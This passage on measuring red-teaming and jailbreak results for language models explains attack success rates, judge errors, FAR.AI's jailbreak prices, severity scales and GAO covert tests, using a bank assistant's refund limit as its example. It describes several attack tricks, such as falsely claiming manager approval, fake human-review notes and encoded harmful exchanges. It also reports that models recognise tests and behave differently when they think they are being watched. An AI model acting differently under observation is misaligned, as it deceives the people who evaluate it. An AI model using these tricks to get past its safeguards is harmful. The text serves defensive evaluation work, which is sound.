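Many tools combine fixed and adaptive parts. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026) reports that garak, an open-source scanner from NVIDIA, supports more than 120 types of attack. Most of garak's probes send prepared prompts or fill in templates, and its detectors check the replies, some by matching strings and others with a trained classifier. One probe uses a model to write each message in response to the target's last reply. Reporting only that garak was run leaves out whether the attacks adapted and how garak scored them, so the bank should record the version, the probes and the detectors.

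Alotaibi and colleagues' framework uses an attacking model to generate new prompts. They give that model no feedback from the target, to keep the attackers independent of the judges. The framework can test more wordings than a fixed list, but an attacker who learns from refusals would behave differently from the attacking model.

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, published on December 1, 2026, combines four public tests with a new one that applies common adversarial techniques. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) defines the score as a weighted average of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, with more weight on refusals. A model that refused everything would therefore not get the top score. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out matters of judgement such as bias.

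The index is more demanding than a list of direct requests, but it is closer to a benchmark than to an attack by a determined person. Artificial Analysis calls it a starting point and plans to add more sophisticated techniques. The company tests closed models through their developers' own services and open models on its own computers without safety classifiers. Those are the conditions an attacker would face, but if a bank puts its own filters around an open model, the published score may not describe the bank's product.

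FAR.AI's leaderboard goes further towards adversarial testing by automatically recombining known techniques, and it reports the results as a price. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that an attacker with FAR.AI's tools could find a jailbreak that works across every tested subject area on Grok 4.5 for $58, or one for cyberattacks alone for $24. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers found none and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. Unlike an ASR, a price shows the budget behind a result. However, these estimates apply only to FAR.AI's search method, and an attacker with a better one might pay much less.

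### The limits of adversarial testing

The result of an adversarial test depends on who did the testing. In FAR.AI's study, an expert's choice of techniques increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold against some models. A company that wants a good result could hire weak testers or stop early. Readers need to know the testers' experience, access, time and budget to interpret a low attack success rate.

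Adaptive tests are also hard to repeat. Human testers learn from one exercise to the next, and automated attackers go out of date. Franco replaced the attacking model between the tests of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 because it was no longer the strongest available. Fable 5.1 did worse, but the new attacker may account for some of the difference. Keeping the old attacker would have made the results easier to compare, but Fable 5.1 would have faced a weaker attack. Testers can avoid this tradeoff by running both attackers on the newer model, though this requires more testing.

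An attacker that learns from a judge's scores may also learn to fool the judge. It can get a high score for a reply that only sounds harmful, just as a phrase scorer can count a cheerful opening as real help. *The Attacker Moves Second* therefore checked all its successful attacks by hand.

No amount of searching proves that a weakness is absent. Red-teamers spent 1,700 hours looking for a universal jailbreak in the final system of Cunningham and colleagues. Their search is much stronger evidence than a clean run on a fixed list, but the next attacker might still find a jailbreak with one more hour of work. The bank should state how long its testers searched and what they found, for example "two experienced testers found no way to exceed the refund limit in 80 hours", instead of calling the assistant secure.

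Models increasingly recognise tests, which affects both fixed and adaptive testing. Anthropic's own audit found that Claude Opus 4.5 tended to do this, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN 66 Evaluating Frontier Models New Gemini and Claude*. A model that behaves more carefully when it detects a test will look safer than it is. A model can also look less safe than it is, since Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions in a simulation after correctly stating that it was one. Published prompts are especially easy to recognise if they have appeared in the training data. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by copying the length, tone and mistakes of real customers' messages. They can also run the same attack in an obvious test and a realistic one to see whether the results differ.

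### Turning discoveries into regression tests

The two methods work best in a cycle, in which adversarial testers find new weaknesses and fixed tests check that the repairs last. Wei, Chen and colleagues recommend turning confirmed discoveries into reusable tests. Suppose one of the bank's testers gets the assistant to exceed its refund limit by claiming that a manager has already approved the payment. The team repeats the attack to confirm it, then removes one part at a time to find out which part makes it work. If the claim of approval is enough by itself, that is the weakness to repair.

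Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that government red-teamers bypassed its early classifiers with notes falsely stating that a person had reviewed the content. Anthropic patched that weakness. When the testers found a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges in a code, the company reworked the safeguards instead of just blocking that one attack.

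If the bank's regression test includes only the tester's exact message, a keyword rule that blocks the word "manager" will pass, but a customer who mentions a supervisor will still get the money. The bank should save the original message together with a dozen variations, some in other languages and some spread over several turns. It should add a few messages from customers who really have spoken to a manager, so that the test also catches over-refusal. As in the invoice test, a script should check the dummy account's balance, not the wording of the reply.

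Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* draws its attacks from public red-teaming contests but keeps the test items private so they stay out of training data. The bank can do the same on a small scale by giving its developers half of the variations and keeping the other half for the final check. If the repaired assistant resists the first half but fails on the second, the developers have fixed the examples without fixing the underlying weakness.

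The list of attacks will grow, and some old ones will stop working on every model the bank might use. The testers can run those once a quarter instead of after every update, but should not delete them, because a new supplier's model may still be vulnerable. They should also spend part of every red-team exercise attacking the latest repair, since the person who found the first way around the refund limit is well placed to look for a second.

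## Measuring and comparing results

Suppose the bank's testers choose 50 targets, each something the assistant must never do, and make 100 attempts at each. Of the 5,000 attempts, 100 succeed, all on the same ten targets. The testers could correctly report an attack success rate of either 2% of attempts or 20% of targets.

### Three success rates

The ASR per attempt is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, here 100 out of 5,000, or 2%. The ASR per target is the share of targets on which at least one attempt succeeded, here ten out of 50, or 20%. The ASR within *k* attempts is the share of targets on which at least one of the first *k* attempts succeeded. If six of the 50 targets had a success within the first ten attempts, the ASR within ten attempts is 12%. A per-target rate means little unless the testers state *k*, because more attempts can raise the rate but never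 lower it.

Published comparisons sometimes mix these rates. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examines a paper reporting that varying a Llama 2 model's sampling settings (which control how randomly it picks tokens) worked on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for GCG. The researchers judged one reply per request for GCG, but for their own method they generated 392 replies per request and judged the most promising one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the two figures do not show which method is better.

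Repeating a request unchanged is a strong attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* describes sending 160 unaltered requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with very random sampling. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was judged harmful. An earlier study tried 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, with about 50 tries each. The best method reached 88%, and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, anyone who reports a new jailbreak's success over many tries should also report the original request's success over the same number of tries.

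Some of those 160 requests should not have been on the list. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Only one of the ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity clearly did so. An answer to a harmless question raises the ASR without showing any weakness in the model.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

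1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If attempts are independent, an attack that succeeds 2% of the time has an 18% chance of working at least once in ten attempts and an 87% chance in 100. A success rate that looks negligible for one message is therefore a serious risk if an attacker can send 100.

Real attempts are seldom independent. Some targets are easier than others, and a model that has refused a request 50 times will probably refuse it again. Three imaginary assistants with the same 2% rate per attempt show how much this matters:

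| Where the 2% comes from | Within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every target has a 2% chance of falling | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| One target in ten has a 20% chance, the rest none | 2% | 9% | 10% |
| One target in 50 always falls, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The formula gives the highest possible figure when targets differ but attempts do not influence one another. An attacker who learns from each refusal can exceed that figure. If the bank closes the attacker's account after five tries, the result will be lower.

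The ranking of two models can reverse as the number of attempts per request increases. If one model always fails on 3% of requests and never on the rest, and another fails 1% of the time on every request, the first looks worse after one attempt. After 100 attempts, the first has still failed on only 3% of requests, while the second has failed at least once on about 63%.

A similar effect appeared in the Llama 2 experiments. Making the sampling more random hardly changed the success rate for a single try, which stayed near 20% except at the most extreme settings. But it gave more of the requests a small chance of success, so the success rate within 49 tries rose.

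Attackers differ from one another, as target models do. One set of totals from Gray Swan's public competitions lists 4,508 participants and 5.7 million attempts, an average of about 1,260 each. 2.8% of the attempts broke a model. If everyone had made the average number of attempts with the same chance of success, practically all of them would have broken a model at least once, but only 1,179 (26%) did. Some people are much better at breaking models than others, and many probably gave up early.

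The bank's testers should therefore run the repeated attempts and publish the success rates after one, ten and 100 tries. Calculating the later rates from the first would require an assumption that is usually false.

### When every attempt fails

A test with no successes does not prove that the success rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

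(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. The upper limit is about 1% after 300 failed attempts and about 10% after 30, so a perfect result on a short test is weak evidence that attacks rarely succeed.

A clean result, meaning a test with no failures, is weaker evidence of safety when the failure is rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares pairs of models, one with half the failure rate of the other, on a test of 520 prompts (the size of AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests). If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result is about 14 times as likely from the safer model, which makes it good evidence. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result barely helps to tell the models apart, because the safer model produces one 77% of the time and the other does so 59% of the time.

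Adding more prompts does not solve the problem of very rare failures. Kaur calculates that if the worse model fails less often than about 1.4 times in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure cannot double the odds in favour of the safer one. Nobody knows whether models fail that rarely on requests for help with weapons, but a developer who suspects they do needs a different kind of evidence.

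These limits assume independent attempts. If the bank's testers reword one trick 300 times, they have tested something closer to one attack than to 300, and the true upper limit is much higher than 1%.

The 3/*n* limit also applies only to the kind of attempt that the testers sampled. If they send 300 English messages through the chat window and none succeeds, they can say that such messages probably succeed less than 1% of the time. They have not tested whether instructions hidden in an invoice would succeed, and sending more chat messages would only make the estimate for chat messages more precise.

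Kaur applies the same reasoning to whole red-team campaigns. Suppose a campaign would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If it fails to break a system, the odds that the system is safe are nine times what the bank previously thought. If the campaign would instead break 85% of safe systems, its failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5. These percentages are invented, and estimating them for a real red team would be hard. But a campaign that breaks nearly every system, safe or unsafe, is a poor way to compare them.

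### Errors by the judge

Someone or something has to decide whether each attempt succeeded. A judge's sensitivity, *s*, is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its specificity, *c*, is the share of failed attempts that it correctly marks as failures. The observed success rate combines the real successes it catches with its false alarms:

observed = *s* × true + (1 − *c*) × (1 − true).

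Solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.96 reports a success rate of 5%. The true rate is (0.05 − 0.04) / 0.86, or about 1.2%. Among 10,000 replies, the judge flags about 105 of the 116 harmful ones and 395 of the 9,884 harmless ones, so nearly four-fifths of the reported successes are false.

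When successes are rare, a small error in the judge's specificity can greatly change the corrected rate. If the specificity were 0.95 instead of 0.96, the true rate would be zero, and if it were 0.97, the true rate would be 2.3%. A team that estimated the specificity from 100 replies could not tell these cases apart. It would be better to have people check every reply the judge flagged.

False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. If this judge's errors were independent, it would flag at least one of 100 harmless replies 98% of the time, so a perfectly safe model could appear to have an ASR of 98% within 100 attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) identifies this as a realistic threat to red-team results, since an attack can look successful just because it generates many candidates for the judge to misclassify.

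The same judge can make different errors on different models. In an example from *Comparison requires valid measurement*, two systems each fail half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each system's replies correctly. Its errors are mostly missed harmful replies for the first system and false alarms for the second, so the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. Testers therefore need the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, not just its overall accuracy.

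Several studies have tested the judges themselves:

| Study | What it compared | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge* | Common safety judges on replies in different styles, and on replies altered to deceive them | A change of style raised the share of harmful replies missed by up to 24 percentage points; deliberate attacks made some judges miss all of them |
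| *PandaGuard* (2025) | A judge that looks for refusal phrases and three language models | The phrase judge always reported higher ASRs and hardly agreed with the models (kappa of 0.07 to 0.13) |
| Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* | 13 model judges given new context or a different definition of safety | The judges could learn from new information but seldom changed their verdicts when it conflicted with their existing idea of safety |

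Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The model judges in *PandaGuard* agreed only moderately with one another, so verdicts can still differ depending on which model replaces the phrase list.

The finding by Alloula and colleagues is the most troublesome for the bank. A $60 refund is a failure only because the bank set a $50 limit. A general safety judge may pass the reply because it is polite and helps the customer, even if the judge's instructions mention the limit. The script that checks the dummy account avoids this problem for refunds, but the bank has no such script for rude or misleading replies.

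Measuring the change in a model's score instead of the score itself removes part of the judge's error. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), a draft benchmark from the ML Commons consortium, scores each model on ordinary harmful prompts and again on the same kind of prompts with known jailbreaks added. It calls the drop in the share of safe replies the resilience gap, and uses the same judges for both scores. If the judge's error rates are the same in both conditions, the false alarms cancel and the observed gap is (*s* + *c* − 1) times the true one. With the judge above, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 8.6. But jailbreaks often change the style of the reply, and Eiras and colleagues found that style affects a judge's errors, so the cancellation will rarely be complete.

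### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard avoids some of these problems by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to find one universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues could not afford to run every attack on all 360 requests, so they tested the attacks in three rounds. An attack first had to work on half of eight requests in a subject area, then on half of another 24, and finally on 75% of the full set of 72.

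Each headline price is the amount the researchers spent attacking a model at random, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. This comes to about $58 per jailbreak for Grok 4.5 (63 jailbreaks) and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (18).

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, though, and some of the 63 may be minor variations of each other. An appendix therefore estimates the cost of finding one, allowing for near-duplicates and for the expense of confirming that it works reliably, which takes 103 requests. A careful attacker screens each candidate on eight requests first, while a careless one runs the full test every time. The estimates for cyberattacks differ widely:

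| Model | Average spent per jailbreak found, all subjects | Finding one for cyberattacks, with screening | Finding one for cyberattacks, without screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 | $206 | $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | $581 | About $6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

FAR.AI's announcement lists the price of breaking Grok 4.5 on cyberattacks as $24 because it uses the simple average. Under other definitions, the price is $206 or $954. The models ranked in the same order under every definition and setting the researchers tried, so the ranking is more reliable than any of the prices.

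The $14,200 figure comes from the 3/*n* limit. When no candidate in a test works, the researchers assume that the share of working candidates is at this upper limit. If that were three in 1,000, an attacker choosing at random would need about 333 tries on average, and the price of testing that many candidates is the lower limit on the cost of finding one that works.

Timm and colleagues say they are 95% confident that, if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker would have to spend at least this much to find it. This claim is somewhat too strong because the formula gives an average cost. If three in 1,000 candidates work, an attacker has a one-in-four chance of finding one within 96 tries. The limit also covers only random search through FAR.AI's own techniques.

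The figure depends as much on the size of the test as on the strength of the model, because a larger test that still found nothing would give a higher figure for the same model. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same $14,200 lower limit for biology, where random search also found no universal jailbreaks for them.

FAR.AI's judge may have affected the biology result. It consists of three automated checks that must all agree. Compared with human labels on 600 replies, it counted only 2.3% of failed attempts as successes, so false alarms could hardly raise a useless attack's score to the 75% needed to pass. But it missed 23.6% of real successes overall and a third of those in biology. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and fail the test. The misses were probably less evenly spread, since an expert's attacks on the older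 Grok 4.3 produced ten universal biology jailbreaks.

Those error rates may be slightly too low. When the judge and the human labels disagreed, the researchers rechecked the reply, and they changed 18 of 84 labels. They did not recheck replies on which both agreed, so the process could only make the judge look more accurate. This matters little for comparing models, because the judge's miss rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 were almost equal, and errors of this size would not explain a difference between 63 jailbreaks and none.

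### One attempt, or a graded conversation

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons. The attacks include single messages and longer conversations. These are its figures for three models released in November 2026, with a calculation of what the chemical rate would become over 100 independent attempts:

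| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Biological, one attempt | Chemical, 100 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 99.7% |

Gemini 4 Neon is four times as likely as GPT-6.2 Astra to fail on the first chemical attempt. If attempts were independent, this difference would almost disappear over 100 attempts. Because they are not independent, the last column illustrates the arithmetic rather than forecasting results.

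Gray Swan's rates and FAR.AI's prices can conflict and still both be correct. A model that fails on 2% of attempts, each time to a different trick, may have no universal jailbreak, while a model with one universal jailbreak may have a very low failure rate per attempt if few attackers know the trick. Scattered failures matter more for someone who wants a single answer, and a universal jailbreak matters more for someone who needs help with every step of a long project.

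Neither measure distinguishes a slightly harmful answer from a disastrous one. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes two scores that the company Scale uses to do this. One rates what the user asked for, and the other rates how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm. Graders score the request before they read the reply, because the same request looks more malicious after a dangerous reply than after a harmless one.

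The two scores together give a priority from P0 (critical) to P2 (medium). If a model writes a working program that scans for security flaws, the finding is medium when the user wanted to check their own code and critical when the user named a victim. Graders score a conversation as a whole, so three partial answers that add up to a working tool count as the tool. They also write four versions of each topic with increasing risk and check that the model becomes more cautious, which also reveals over-refusal.

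Separate scores help a developer decide what to fix first. They are harder to compare between companies, because each company sets its own boundary between medium and critical. When Scale compared six models on 1,849 prompts, it used a yes-or-no rule and a model judge. The worst model, which had open weights, gave a harmful answer to 44% of the prompts. Every closed model from a leading developer stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%. All of the prompts were single messages, so the test leaves out requests split across several messages, which Scale's graders look for. Scale sells red-team testing, but it describes the comparison in enough detail for readers to see what it measured.

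### Severity and the dispute over Fable 5

The dispute behind the June 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5 was about how much a jailbreak added to what attackers could already do. Amazon's researchers had used the jailbreak to get Fable 5 to find flaws, and Anthropic argued that weaker models could find the same ones. Success rates could not have settled this because they don't measure what other models can do.

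When Anthropic made the model available again in July, it published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale so that companies and governments could discuss such cases in the same terms. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Four separate scores determine the level:

| Axis | What it measures | What lowers the score |
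|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Unreliable output that only an expert could sort through |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or task the technique works on | A technique that works on a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into an attack | A user who has to do much of the work |
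| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a finder who keeps it secret |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated informational, even if it is public and works every time. Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise, for instance if the developer has no quick fix, but cannot lower.

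Adding the four scores together can hide an important difference. A trick that anyone can copy but that helps only a little may get the same total as a secret one that gives experts serious help. The first calls for a quick patch, while the second may call for restricting who can use the model. A report should therefore give all four scores as well as the level.

If Anthropic was right about the weaker models, the flaw-finding in the Fable 5 case would score zero. The one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw would need a separate assessment. Anthropic has an interest here, since the first step of its scale is the argument it made in its defence. The criterion is still reasonable, because help that attackers can get elsewhere adds little danger. But the result depends on which other tools the assessor considers, and someone other than the developer should choose them.

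FAR.AI's results also leave open whether the answers were correct and how much they would help an attacker. Timm and colleagues checked instead that the answers were specific and relevant. A universal jailbreak on their leaderboard shows that the safeguards failed, but its severity depends on what the model knows.

### GAO's four covert tests

*Artificial Intelligence*, a November 2026 report from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes four undercover tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO, which investigates for Congress, ran the tests in spring 2026. Two of the chatbots gave information for an attack with an explosive device, and the other two gave information for attacks on the electrical grid. Each test took less than 12 hours. In every test, the chatbot's safeguards refused requests, removed text or suspended an account, but the investigators got past them with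 common techniques.

GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and expert interviews, and judged them feasible. Few red teams check feasibility this way. Doing so makes the tests better evidence of real harm than a judge model's score would be, and it keeps the finding from depending on how one defines a refusal.

The tests show that each of the four products could fail in this way in spring 2026, but they do not give a success rate. Even if the four tests were a random sample of all such tests, four successes out of four would be consistent with a true rate as low as 47%. The tests were also not repeated trials of one task, and GAO identifies the products only as Platforms A to D. Nobody can use the results to rank the chatbots, or to predict how the two that faced the grid scenario would have handled the explosives scenario.

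GAO says that the information was not new but that the chatbots put it together in hours instead of weeks or months. A comparison group would strengthen this claim about capability gain. A second team could try to write the same plans in the same time using only a search engine.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a blog post about the full report, states that the investigators first tried prompts written in advance, which failed on all four products, and succeeded only when they improvised. It also reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's replies and found that three fell short of its current policy. If so, the failure rate was 0.9% per reply but 100% per test. The rate per test is the relevant one for an attacker willing to spend a day on the task.

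### What a result must state

A reader can compare two results only if both include at least the following information. The examples come from the bank's imaginary test of 50 targets.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System and date | The model's version, its reasoning setting, the system prompt, filters and tools, and the week of the test |
| Attacker | A customer with one account who sees only the assistant's replies |
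| Targets | 50 forbidden actions, and how the testers chose them |
| Attack | The method, whether it adapted to replies, and 100 attempts per target |
| Counts | 100 successes in 5,000 attempts; ten of 50 targets, six of them within ten attempts |
| Uncertainty | A 95% interval of 11% to 33% for the share of targets |
| Judge | The rule for success, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity on this assistant's replies |
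| Severity | The largest sum that the assistant paid out |
| Side effects | The share of honest requests that it refused |

The interval is wide because there are only 50 targets. Treating the 5,000 attempts as independent would make it much narrower, but 100 attempts on the same target mostly provide information about that target. To learn about other forbidden actions, the testers should add targets instead of attempts.

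If any of the first four items differs between two tests, a difference in ASR may come from the tests rather than the systems. When the bank compares two suppliers, it should keep the targets, attack and number of attempts the same and change only the model. If it uses an adaptive attacker, the prompts will differ, so it should give the attacker the same budget for both models.

Testers should also keep the raw records, which Goel and colleagues list as the prompts, replies, times, model versions, attack settings and exact configuration of the judge. *Comparison requires valid measurement* warns that researchers often cannot correct a faulty comparison because they saved only the totals. With the full records, another team can rescore the replies with a better judge, or recount them for a different number of attempts, even after the supplier has withdrawn the model.
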